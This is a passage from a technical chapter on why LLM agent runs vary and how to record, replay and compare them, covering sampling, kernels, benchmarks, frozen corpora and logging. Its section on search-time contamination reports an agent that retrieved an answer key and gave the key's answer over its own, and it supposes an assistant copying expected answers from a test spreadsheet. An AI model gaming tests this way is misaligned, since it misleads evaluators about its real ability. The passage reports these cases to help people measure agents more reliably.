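p(i) = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T),

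where T is the temperature. Suppose two tokens score 12.0 and 11.9 and no other token comes close. At T = 1, their probabilities are about 52% and 48%. At T = 0.1, they are 73% and 27%. As T approaches zero, the higher-scoring token takes all the probability, so a server set to zero simply picks the top token. This removes the random draw, and the output would repeat exactly if the scores did. On most services they don't.

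He (2025), in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a post from the AI company Thinking Machines, measured the effect by sending one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. According to Mahale (2026), in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions*, the completions included 80 distinct texts. All shared their first 102 tokens and split at the 103rd. Chugh, in *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, reports that 992 completions continued with one token at that point and 8 with another. Those 8 can account for at most 8 of the distinct texts, so the other 992 must have split many more times later.

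The differences begin with rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. In ordinary floating-point arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Thinking Machines found that a server already produces the same output each time it receives exactly the same batch of requests, so the main problem isn't that parallel processors finish their parts of a sum in an unpredictable order, as engineers often assume.

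The batch changes between runs. A server groups requests that arrive at about the same time, and the size of the group affects how the server's kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic, divide up their sums. The scores for the clerk's prompt therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the service. The difference is usually too small to matter, but when two tokens are nearly tied, it can reverse their order, and the model then continues from a different token. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values around 12 are 0.0625 apart, so close scores can easily tie or swap places. Willison (2025) quotes the post's warning that servers built on other kinds of processor have the same problem.

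A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever the batch size. With such kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. Thinking Machines also released code that makes Qwen3-8B's output repeatable under vLLM, a program for serving models.

This repeatability slows the server down. Kernels normally switch methods as the batch grows, because the fastest method for one request leaves much of the processor idle with a hundred, and vice versa. A kernel that must always add in the same order can't switch freely, so it loses some speed. Morph's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2026), a page from a company that sells code-editing models, puts the overhead of full determinism at about 34%. The overhead could differ a lot on another model or processor, so a builder should measure it.

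Batch-invariant kernels don't remove every numerical difference between servers. In *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) found that a model's responses can vary with the batch size and with the number and version of the graphics processors. Reasoning models were especially sensitive, because a small difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought. A year after the Thinking Machines post, Mahale concluded that a repeated run is valid only on one fixed combination of hardware and software. A company that moves its model to newer processors should therefore expect some repeated runs to differ from the originals, even with batch-invariant kernels.

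Customers of a hosted model can't install kernels on the provider's servers, but they can measure the variation by repeating a task several times without deliberately changing anything. If the assistant opens the amendment in 93 to 97 of every 100 unchanged runs, a new prompt that raises the figure from 94 to 96 may have had no effect. Mahale recommends this kind of baseline wherever batch invariance isn't available.

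### How small differences compound

Suppose the model has received exactly the same text as in an earlier run. Let p be the probability that it makes the same choice at the next step, and q the probability that the source then returns the same result. A trajectory of n steps repeats exactly with probability

(p · q)ⁿ.

If p = 0.95 and the source never changes, a ten-step trajectory repeats with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60. If q = 0.97, each step repeats with probability 0.95 × 0.97 = 0.9215, and all ten repeat with probability 0.9215¹⁰ ≈ 0.44.

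| Steps | Source never changes | Source repeats 97% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 92% |
| 5 | 77% | 66% |
| 10 | 60% | 44% |
| 20 | 36% | 19% |
| 40 | 13% | 4% |

With preloaded retrieval, the program sends the same query every time, so only that query's result can change between runs. The model receives the same documents with probability 0.97, however difficult the question is. Its answer may still vary, but not because the model chose a different search. In a hybrid arrangement, the preloaded documents repeat in the same way, and variation compounds only across the model's own calls.

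These probabilities are illustrative. Multiplying them doesn't require the steps to be independent, because each is the probability that a step repeats given that everything before it was the same. The calculation does assume that every step is equally likely to repeat, which is rarely true. Nine steps that each repeat 99.5% of the time and one close decision that repeats 63% of the time also give an overall probability of about 60%. In that case, the builder should look for the close decision. For the clerk's assistant, it might be whether to open the amendment, a decision that the hybrid arrangement removes.

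The formula also counts any difference between two runs as a failure to repeat, so 44% is the chance that they follow identical steps. The chance that they end with the same documents is higher, because they can search in a different order and still find them.

### Sixty thousand runs of coding agents

Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much repeated runs differ. They used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks in which an agent has to fix a reported problem in a software project and automated tests check the fix. They combined three open-weight models with two harnesses and two temperatures, zero and each model developer's recommended value. They ran each of the 12 combinations ten times on all 500 tasks, producing 60,000 trajectories and 1.88 million tool calls.

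Within a single combination, the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature to zero did not narrow the spread. In R2E-Gym, one of the two harnesses, Qwen3-32B scored between 19.8% and 25.2% at a temperature of zero. That setting also lowered some models' scores. In nano-agent, the other harness, DeepSWE-preview solved 31.4% of tasks at its recommended temperature and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2 scored about the same at both.

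The agents read project files that did not change between runs, so changing web pages and search rankings did not affect these results. An agent that searches the live web would presumably vary more. Neither harness shortened the history during a run, so the study doesn't measure how much variation summaries of old steps would add.

Bjarnason and colleagues also found the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For DeepSWE-preview in nano-agent, the median position was token 5 at the recommended temperature and token 56 at zero. For Qwen3-32B, the medians were token 9 and token 32. A temperature of zero therefore delayed the first difference by a sentence or two, but it always came within the first 1% of the run.

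Such a split can change a model's tool calls, as it did in two runs where Qwen3-32B had to add a method to the Paginator class in the web framework Django. At a temperature of zero, its reasoning was identical for the first 93 tokens. Then it proposed searching for the class in one run and checking the Django source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file whose location it had assumed, found the class and put the new method in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, read more of the surrounding code and solved the task. The wider search probably helped, although a single pair of runs can't establish that it made the difference.

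A score hides most of this variation because it averages over hundreds of tasks. The table below uses the study's results from five attempts at each task at the recommended temperatures.

| Agent | Average score | Solved every time | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym | 34.4% | 15.5% | 37.4% | 47.1% |
| Devstral-2 in nano-agent | 63.5% | 49.1% | 27.1% | 23.8% |

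More than a quarter of the tasks came out differently from one Devstral-2 attempt to another, but the overall score had a standard deviation of only 1.1 points because gains on some tasks offset losses on others. The clerk asks one question at a time, so a bad run isn't offset by better results on other questions.

For a builder who is comparing two designs, the spread determines how many runs are necessary. If single-run scores have a standard deviation of σ points and the builder wants to detect a difference of δ points, the usual formula is

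n ≈ 2 · (1.96 + 0.84)² · σ² / δ²

runs of each design. The constants correspond to a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With the study's median σ of 1.5 points, a two-point difference takes 9 runs of each design and a one-point difference takes 36. Many of the comparisons that builders rely on come from a single run of each system, so a gain of two or three points may be noise.

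### Tasks that vary and tasks that repeat

Agents whose trajectories almost never match still get the same outcome every time on many tasks. Wang, He and colleagues (2026) found this in *CONTRACTBENCH*, where they compared repeated runs by 25 models on 33 tasks. Each task requires an agent to reuse something a tool has returned, such as a signed download link, before it expires and without altering a character. A simulated clock, fixed random seeds and a temperature of zero removed several sources of variation. There were usually three runs for each model on each task, and all the runs had the same outcome in 86.6% of the 733 model-task pairs.

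This is limited evidence that the runs made the same calls, because the comparison apparently covers only their scores. A model that fails a task three times in three different ways would count as consistent. Still, the figure implies that most pairs were close to certain success or certain failure. A model that succeeds 90% of the time would get the same outcome in three independent runs only 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73).

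Variation was concentrated in eight tasks, but less strongly than Wang and colleagues claim. They attribute most of the variation to these tasks and describe the other 25 as essentially deterministic, yet the eight contained only 43 of the about 98 pairs that varied. If the pairs were spread evenly over the tasks, about 24% varied in the eight and about 10% in the rest. A builder who reran only the eight worst tasks would miss more than half of the pairs that varied.

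Most of the eight involve expiring credentials, limits on how often the agent may call a service, or long chains of steps in which one mistake spoils the rest. Because of timing, an otherwise harmless difference in the order of calls can cause a failure. Suppose three links expire after 10, 30 and 60 seconds, and each download takes 8 seconds. An agent that starts with the shortest-lived link gets all three files. An agent that leaves that link until last reaches it after 16 seconds, when it has already expired, even though it makes the same three calls. On real services, network delays would add variation that the simulated clock excluded.

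A new version of a model can change the results far more than another run of the old one. GPT-5 passed 70.7% of the episodes, GPT-5.1 passed 48.5% and GPT-5.2 passed 74.8%. The difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 could be noise, but the drop to GPT-5.1 is too large for that. OpenAI released these models under separate names, so builders could choose when to switch. If a provider made a change that large without changing the model's name, builders could detect it only from the results, and might spend days looking for a fault in the harness. Wang and colleagues recorded the exact model identifier with every result, which would reveal a change to the model only if the identifier also changed.

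### Search services that change without notice

A web search service adds variation that no model setting can remove. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in DiscoBench, a set of 211 questions that take several searches to answer. The paper's agents searched through Tavily, a commercial service that does not publish how it builds its index or ranks its results. The same query can return different excerpts on another day, in a different order and from different sites, because web pages change and Tavily can alter its ranking without notice.

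The agents depended heavily on those results. Without the search tool, the accuracy of the best one fell from 43.1% to 2.4%.

Tao and colleagues argue that the questions can still be answered. They chose facts that don't change over time and that many public sources contain, so a reasonable search should find at least one of those sources. Two runs may then both succeed, even if they take different routes and use different numbers of calls. This is plausible, but they did not measure how often Tavily's results changed or how many answers changed with them. It also depends on choosing such questions. Halden's current terms, for example, appear on only a few pages and can change.

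Tao and colleagues recommend running all the agents in a comparison within a short period, so that they search nearly the same version of the web. If one agent is tested in June and another in September, they differ in the web they search as well as in their design. Tao and colleagues also recommend saving the raw search responses, so that a run can be repeated without searching again. They advise reading a failed trajectory before blaming the model, since a useful page may have ranked lower that day.

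### When a difference matters

A second run that makes different tool calls is usually harmless if it retrieves the same evidence, but if the evidence differs, the clerk may get a different deadline. The table compares possible second runs with the original five-call run.

| What the second run does | Evidence | Answer | Does the difference matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the amendment before the agreement | The same | 90 days | No |
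| Doesn't fetch the supplier's terms page | Less, but the amendment had settled the question | 90 days | Only for cost |
| Stops after the agreement | The amendment is missing | 60 days | Yes, because the clerk may miss the deadline |
| Also opens the Hallam Plastics contract | More than the task needs | 90 days | Yes, because Hallam's prices are now in the context |
| Finds an amendment signed since the first run | New | A new notice period | Yes, and the second answer is the right one |

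A builder who compared only the answers would miss the Hallam case. On a second run, the agent might also open a planted page that it didn't open on the first, so a single clean run is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

If a tool-only assistant opens the amendment in 95 runs out of 100, then 9.5% of the time only one of two independent runs will open it (2 × 0.95 × 0.05). Asking twice would therefore expose most of the errors. But in about one pair in 400 (0.05² = 0.25%), both runs would miss the amendment and give the same wrong deadline. This would happen much more often if the misses had a systematic cause, such as a file name that hides what the document is.

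Early differences between runs are hardest to spot when every later step still works. One DiscoBench question concerns an award-winning game by the studio Pathea Games, but both *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock* fit. The rest of the question depends on which one the agent picks. If it picks *Portia*, the next search still returns a genuine publisher, and nothing afterwards reveals that the agent is researching the wrong game. A second run that picked *Sandrock* would look just as orderly. The agent could ask the user which game they meant, but on ambiguous steps like this one, most of the models Tao and colleagues tested usually guessed.

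For open-ended questions, it can be useful for runs to retrieve different evidence. One run might attribute Halden's higher prices to an energy surcharge, and another to a fire at a paper mill. Both could be right, and the clerk would learn more from both than from either alone. Repeated attempts also helped in the coding study, where DeepSWE-preview solved 34.4% of tasks on a single attempt but 52.9% at least once in five. That gain depended on automated tests that could identify the successful attempt. The clerk has no such test for explanations of a price rise, so someone would have to read the sources behind each one.

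## Recording a run and repeating it

When two runs of the clerk's assistant give different deadlines, the model, the harness or the documents may have changed. The builder can't tell which from the answers alone, but can find out by comparing records of both runs, as long as they include whatever changed. The builder can then test a suspected cause by repeating the run with everything else held fixed.

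### Live reruns and controlled replays

A live rerun shows what the assistant would do if the clerk asked today. A controlled replay uses recorded or frozen tool responses, so it shows what the assistant would do with the information it had before. Khatchadourian (2026) separates the two designs in *Replayable Financial Agents* because a difference in a live rerun may come from the agent or from changed tool responses. He asks evaluators to state which conditions they held fixed.

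Suppose the assistant gives a notice period of 90 days in October and 120 in November. Repeating the November run live would probably give 120 again, which wouldn't explain the change. The builder can instead give November's model and harness the tool responses recorded in October. If the assistant now answers 90 days, the likely cause is the documents or search results, but if it still answers 120, the cause is more likely the model or the harness. One replay isn't enough for either conclusion, because the model's choices vary from run to run.

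### What to record and what to freeze

The harness should write the record as the run happens, with a separate identifier for each run. The record needs:

1. The model identifier in the request and the one the provider returned.
2. The settings in the request as sent, including any the harness left out.
3. The full instructions and tool definitions, and the versions of the harness and the parser (the code that extracts a decision from the model's text).
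4. The starting state, including preloaded documents, saved memory and any data the tools can change.
5. Every call with its complete arguments, and every result or error with its content and time.
6. Every retry as its own entry, linked to the attempt it follows.
7. The stopping rule, the condition that ended the run, and the final answer.

Khatchadourian's own logs were wrong about the second item. They recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the requests had omitted the temperature, so the models had run at the provider's default.

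For a controlled replay, the builder freezes everything except the component under test. The frozen parts include the tool responses, the date the tools report and the assistant's memory. If the tools can change data, the harness has to restore that data before each attempt. The random seed is worth recording, but reusing it doesn't guarantee that a hosted model will repeat its output.

### How much of two runs to compare

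Khatchadourian's Determinism-Faithfulness Assurance Harness (DFAH) defines five levels for comparing repeated runs. The right-hand column applies them to the contract question.

| What to compare | A difference it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Final decision | 60 days in one run, 90 in another |
| Set of tool names | Only one run used `fetch_page` |
| Sequence of tool names | One run searched the web before reading any file |
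| Names and arguments | One run opened the amendment, the other opened Hallam's contract |
| Names, arguments and results | Both runs fetched Halden's terms page, but the page had changed |

If two runs match at one level of the tool record, they also match at every coarser level. For example, two runs with the same sequence of tool names must have the same set of tool names. The final decision is separate from these levels, because two runs can make the same calls and reach different decisions.

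To summarise many cases, DFAH uses unanimity. For a case q with k trials,

U(q) = 1 if all k trials match at the chosen level, and 0 otherwise.

The overall score is the average of U(q) over the cases. A score of 84% means that all trials agreed on 84% of the cases, which is stricter than 84% of trials agreeing with a reference run.

Khatchadourian applied this to 2,957 existing runs of agents on two invented financial tasks. In one, the agent looked into transaction alerts and chose to dismiss, investigate or escalate each one. In the other, it handled errors in financial data by choosing to fix, escalate or quarantine each record. The table gives five of the 12 configurations, each of which combined a model, its provider and a task.

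| Configuration | Trials per case | Same decision | Same set of tools | Same sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, data errors | 3 | 84% | 56% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4, data errors | 3 | 64% | 36% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, alerts | 3 | 82% | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, alerts | 8 | 86% | 100% | 92% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, alerts | 8 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The agent in the first row looks fairly consistent if only its decisions are compared, but it repeated its sequence of tools on only about a quarter of the cases. In one case involving a negative trade price, all three trials ended in quarantine, but only one called the tool that escalates the problem to a person. GPT-OSS had three cases of the reverse, in which the sequence stayed the same but the decision changed.

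The rows aren't directly comparable, because more trials make unanimity less likely. An agent that gives one decision with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1 is unanimous 73% of the time over three independent trials, but only 43% of the time over eight (0.9⁸ + 0.1⁸). The hosted models had only three trials per case, so their scores would probably have been lower with eight.

Tool names also give little information about an agent that retrieves documents, since it may use `read_file` for everything. In a follow-up, *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian (2026) recorded arguments and results as well. He ran GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5 three times on each of 100 similar cases, and 570 of the 600 runs produced usable groups. This time he measured the average share of trials that gave a case's most common result.

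| Model | Decision | Sequence of names | Names, arguments and results |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.1% | 69.4% | 51.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.2% | 66.9% | 45.0% |

With three trials, this measure can't fall below 33%, so the last column is closer to its minimum than it looks. In one case, Claude Sonnet 5 called the same four tools in the same order and escalated in all three trials. But in one trial it searched for earlier fixes with a differently worded pattern and found nothing, while in the other two it found a record of 50 similar cases. Strict comparison also counts harmless differences, such as the wording of the reason the agent gives a human reviewer. Someone has to read the changed cases to see which differences matter.

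### When the recorder is wrong

The original DFAH logs had more serious faults than the temperature error. If the parser couldn't find a valid decision in the model's text, the program supplied a default (investigate for alerts, quarantine for data errors) without recording this. Some of the apparent agreement may therefore come from parsing failures, possibly including the three quarantines in the trade-price case. The program also rewrote the logs of cases whose decisions had changed, which were among those most worth inspecting, and left their lists of tool outputs empty.

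Repeating a run won't expose a fault that affects every record in the same way. In *DFAH-Bench*, Khatchadourian took 48 runs in which repeated trials matched perfectly, then deleted the first call from every record. The records still matched, even when he deleted all the calls. A check for required tools caught the deletions in only 24 of the 48 runs, because the tools were optional in the others. Comparing each record with a second list, which the program had made as each tool finished, caught the deletions in all 48.

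Both lists came from the same program, so the check would have missed any call that neither list captured. For the clerk's assistant, the file store's access log would be a more independent source. If the log shows that the store served three files but the trajectory contains only two, the record is incomplete, and nobody should score the run until they know why.

An empty record is also ambiguous, because the agent may have made no calls or the recorder may have failed. The harness should therefore write an explicit entry when a run ends without any calls.

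### Calls the recording doesn't contain

In a controlled replay, the model may request something it didn't request in the original run. If the recording contains a search for "Halden Packaging contract" and the model now searches for "Halden supply agreement", the harness has no recorded result to return. If the model has a 95% chance of repeating each choice, as in the earlier illustration, about 40% of ten-step replays would include at least one different choice (1 − 0.95¹⁰).

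Some of those choices only change the order of the calls, which the harness can handle by looking up each response by its tool name and arguments. If it played the responses back in their original order instead, a model that requested the amendment might receive the price list. The harness can ignore differences in formatting, such as the order of named arguments. It shouldn't treat similar queries as identical, because a search for the 2025 amendment would then return the results of a search for the 2023 agreement.

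For calls that still have no match, the builder has four main options.

| What the harness does | Advantage | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| Stops the replay | Every response the model received is genuine | The remaining runs are the ones that behaved most like the original |
| Returns an error | The run continues and no request leaves the company | The model may treat a gap in the recording as evidence that a document doesn't exist |
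| Calls the live tool | The model gets a real result | The run mixes information from two dates |
| Searches a frozen corpus (a fixed collection of documents) | Any query gets a result, and the same query gets the same one | The model can find only what someone collected, in an order the live service might not use |

Stopping a replay when the model makes an unrecorded call can make a changed agent look better or worse than it is. Suppose a builder tests a new prompt with 100 replays. In 60, the model makes only recorded calls and opens the amendment. In the other 40, it makes an unrecorded search and the replay stops, though 30 of those runs would have found the amendment with working tools. The true success rate is 90%, but leaving out the stopped runs gives 100%, and counting them as failures gives 60%.

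The builder should report how many replays stopped and calculate the result both ways. Sometimes the missing runs can't change the conclusion. In another part of *DFAH-Bench*, one system completed at least 81 banking tasks. A second completed 70 and had seven unknown outcomes, so it could have completed at most 77.

Returning an error changes the model's behaviour. The model may retry, answer from memory or choose a more powerful tool, as several models did after temporary errors in the privilege study. The error message should at least state that the replay has no result for this call. "No files found" would be false, and the model might reasonably conclude from it that the company has no amendment.

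Live calls during a replay bring back the variation the replay was meant to remove. They also send requests, which may contain private text, to an outside server, and a tool that changes data would change it again. If the harness saves each live result to the recording, later replays can reuse it, but the recording then mixes results from several dates.

*Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes a network replay layer that uses the first option. The method, which trains agents to fix software, returns to a decision in a finished run, restores the files as they were, tries a different action and lets the agent continue. The difference between the two outcomes is the training signal for the original action, so the environment has to behave the same way on both branches.

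A few tasks had tests that sent requests over the internet. For these, the researchers ran the reference solution once and captured every request and response. During training, a replay layer returns a captured response only if the request method, web address and hash of the request's body all match. Otherwise, the layer reports an error and the researchers exclude the task. A frozen mirror supplies the same version of every software package each time.

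Exclusion is reasonable here because the researchers had 3,472 training tasks and the test programs mostly make the same requests. A search agent writes its own queries, so the same rule would exclude far more.

Li and colleagues also ran each reference solution three times and discarded tasks whose tests didn't give identical results. This removed 6.8% of candidates from one source and 9.4% from another. By the same arithmetic as Khatchadourian's example, a task whose tests fail independently in one run out of ten would pass this filter 73% of the time. The filter catches very unreliable tests much better than slightly unreliable ones. The researchers acknowledge that some variation remained.

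### State that the recording misses

A builder may want to restart a failed run from the middle, for example to see whether a different query at the fourth call would have made it succeed. The tools must then be restored to the state they were in at that point. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, tested how well this works in AppWorld, a set of simulated everyday apps where agents complete tasks by writing code.

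They reran the recorded code from all 71 failed runs in an archive of an old GPT-4o agent, using fresh copies of the apps. No model took part, so any difference came from the environment. They replayed each run twice with the declared settings and twice with the random-number generator also reset before every interaction, for 284 replays in total. The number of runs they could reproduce depended on what had to match, as the table shows.

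| What had to match | Declared settings | With the generator reset |
|---|---|---|
| Printed output, database changes and test verdict | 42 | 68 |
| Database changes and test verdict | 66 | 70 |
| Test verdict only | 70 | 70 |

Resetting the generator made 26 failing runs pass the strictest check. But 25 of the 29 runs that failed this check with the declared settings first differed from the original in the printed expiry details of a login token. When Liu and Lu let those 25 continue, 24 made the same database changes and reached the same verdict as the original. The other didn't finish in the time allowed.

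Ignoring such text would be risky in a replay with a live model, because the model might react to it. A weak check can also miss differences between runs. With the declared settings, four runs had the right output and verdict but different data in the simulated phone's database.

Even the strictest check missed some differences. Liu and Lu took one case that had passed it under both settings and added a request to send a password-reset code. The request and response were identical in both copies, but the copies stored different data because their random-number generators were in different states.

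The same case involved 20 logins. Liu and Lu then logged out of the latest session and used the first token for one request to read data and one to write it. With the generator reset, all 20 logins had produced the same token, so logging out cancelled it and the app refused both requests. With the declared settings, the logins had produced 20 different tokens, though the program printed only the first. Both requests worked, and the write added a playlist row to the database.

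These selected cases from one old version of AppWorld show that a replay that matches past output may still respond incorrectly to a new call, but they don't show how common the problem is. A tool that only reads files has less hidden state, but it may still keep a login session, a count of recent requests or a position in a list of results. A builder who plans to restart runs from the middle has to save these too.

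### Frozen corpora

A frozen corpus avoids most unmatched calls because it can return results for any query. The best-known example for research agents is BrowseComp-Plus, which several studies in earlier sections used. It adapts BrowseComp, a test for agents that browse the live web, by replacing the web with stored documents.

A fixed set of documents keeps a question from becoming easier when someone publishes a new page about it. It also lets researchers choose the retriever and change it while holding the model constant. They can't control either the documents or the retriever on the live web. On the same documents, a better retriever doubled an agent's accuracy in some cases. Researchers using a commercial search service couldn't have separated that effect from the model's own ability.

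The fixed collection also leaves out much of what makes live search difficult. Its pages don't change, fail to load or block access, attackers can't add pages to it, and it is tiny compared with the web. A high score on BrowseComp-Plus therefore shows that an agent can find evidence in a small, stable collection, which is only part of what it has to do on the web.

Freezing the documents also doesn't prevent a model from answering from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests this with 335 questions about facts published in the 90 days before the test was built. Every agent scored below 2% without search. With search, agents scored 25–40 points lower than on BrowseComp, and the earlier rankings no longer reliably predicted which would do best. The new questions may also be harder for other reasons, so memory may not account for the whole drop.

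A test like this goes out of date because later models will have learned the facts in training. It also can't be repeated exactly, because it runs on the live web. A builder needs both a frozen collection for comparing two versions of an assistant and a smaller set of live questions, replaced regularly, for checking whether the assistant still works.

### When the search finds the answer key

A live test can also fail because its questions and answers are online. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) ran three Perplexity search agents on public tests including Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-written questions. For about 3.4% of those questions, the agents retrieved a copy of the test from Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. One agent found the answer key, compared it with its own calculation and gave the key's answer instead.

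Blocking Hugging Face lowered accuracy on the affected questions by about 15%. This is at most half a point over the whole exam, which matters only when the leading systems have close scores. The check covered only one site and relied only on web addresses, so it probably missed other copies. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page in the same tests, possibly because their tools couldn't read its dataset previews.

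The problem can be much worse for older tests. In *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined six medical benchmarks and divided leaks into three kinds. The mildest is a search result whose address points to the benchmark, the second is a page with the question or its source passage, and the most serious is a page with both the question and the answer.

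The agent Tongyi DeepResearch retrieved the answer for nearly a quarter of the questions in MedMCQA, an older set of medical exam questions. Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions sampled from MedQA, another exam-based set.

Retrieving an answer doesn't always change the score, since the agent may have answered correctly without it. Wang and colleagues estimate that leaks inflated scores by up to 4%. The 4% figure comes from a subset of only 149 questions, so it represents about six questions. Their estimates also compare questions with and without leaks and assume that the two groups are equally difficult, which may not be true.

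Anthropic corrected its BrowseComp results in the system card for Claude Opus 4.6. After improving its detection, it found 11 more problems that a multi-agent version had solved in an unintended way. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the system still solved eight, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. For the best single-agent version, Anthropic found three more such problems and marked them wrong without rerunning them, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. The multi-agent result suggests that this second correction may have been too harsh, because an agent that used a leak might have succeeded without it.

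No single filter catches every online copy of a test. Some test creators include a marker string so that developers can exclude the test from training data, but Han and colleagues found copies with the marker removed. Date filters depend on accurate page dates, and a list of blocked sites covers only known copies. The researchers recommend using several filters together, then searching the retrieved text for the test questions. That search is possible only if the record includes the tool results as well as the calls.

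Fixing a leak can also make an old run impossible to repeat. Han and colleagues asked for several copies of Humanity's Last Exam to be removed, and acknowledge that this may prevent others from reproducing their study. Publishing the full logs helps outsiders check a result, but the logs contain the questions and answers, so publishing them can create another leak.

Contamination can happen inside a company too. If the team that tests the clerk's assistant keeps a spreadsheet of questions and expected answers on the shared drive, `search_files` may find it. The assistant would then copy the answer, 90 days, from the spreadsheet and pass the test without opening the amendment.

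### Private data in the log

A complete record contains everything the model read, including what it didn't need. In the hospital case from *PrivacyPeek*, a full log would hold the patient's identity number and home address, although the answer included neither. If the clerk's assistant opens the Hallam contract by mistake, Hallam's prices stay in the log long after the run. An engineer investigating a complaint about Halden could then read a contract they don't have permission to open on the drive.

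Deleting the unneeded data from the log would also delete the evidence that the assistant had read it. Keeping no record isn't a good answer either, because the Medicare breach came to light through OpenAI's records of its agents' runs.

For documents on the company's own drive, the log can store the path and version number instead of the text. Anyone who wants to read the document must then open it through the drive, which checks their current access rights. This works only if the drive keeps old versions. For public web pages, the log should store the text, because the pages may change and nobody else is likely to keep copies.

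A hash that replaces a private value can show that the value changed but not what changed, as Khatchadourian points out. An ordinary hash also may not hide a short value. For example, an attacker can hash all one billion possible nine-digit identity numbers and look for a match. A keyed hash prevents this as long as the key stays secret.

The company can also keep two logs, one short and one full. The short log records tool names, document identifiers, refusals, times and token counts. This is enough to detect loops and over-retrieval, and many people could have access to it. The full log is needed for replay, and should have few readers and an early deletion date. Search queries belong in the full log because they may contain names or prices.

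A controlled replay of the full log sends the private data to the model again, and also to the provider if the model is hosted. Replacing the data with invented values in the same format would avoid this, but the model might respond differently. Outside researchers may have to work with less than the full record. Liu and Lu kept their complete archive private because it contains protected benchmark material, and released summary tables and redacted programs instead.

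### A record of the contract question

Suppose the clerk asks about the Halden contract on 6 October 2026, and the assistant uses the hybrid arrangement and the access policy from the section on enforcing limits. The record opens with the question, the model identifiers sent and returned, the settings sent, the instructions, the four tool definitions and the versions of the harness, parser and access policy. It also shows that the assistant had no saved memory. The stopping rule ends the run after ten tool calls or when the model returns an answer. The events follow.

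| Event | What happened | What the log keeps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The program loaded the 2023 agreement and the 2025 amendment | Paths, version numbers and keyed hashes |
| 2 | `search_web` for "Halden Packaging standard terms" timed out | The query, the error and the time |
| 3 | The harness retried event 2 and received the terms page and a trade-directory entry | The full results, linked to event 2 |
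| 4 | `fetch_page` loaded Halden's terms page | The address and the full text |
| 5 | The model requested the address from the directory, and the harness refused | The address and the rule; no request left the company |
| 6 | The model answered that the contract renews on 1 March 2027 and that notice, now 90 days instead of 60, is due by 1 December 2026 | The full answer and the reason the run ended |

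Someone who read only the answer wouldn't learn about the timeout or the refused address, which the purchasing department may need to check.

The access policy also makes this run easier to replay. It allows only eight search phrases, so the harness can run all eight searches at the start and store the results, along with any pages on Halden's domain that they list. A frozen copy of Halden's folder and its search index can answer any file request. Every call the policy allows then has a result in a replay. Running all eight searches every time also prevents the search company from telling which phrase the model chose. None of this would work for the question about Halden's prices, because nobody can list those searches in advance.

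Suppose the company switches to a new model in November. It replays the October record 50 times, and the assistant answers 90 days every time. In a live rerun, the assistant answers 120 days. The amendment is the same in both records, but Halden's terms page now gives 120 days for annual contracts. The new page prompted the new answer, which is wrong because the published terms apply only where the agreement leaves a point open. The company can replay the October record another 50 times, with only the terms page replaced, to measure how often the model makes this mistake.
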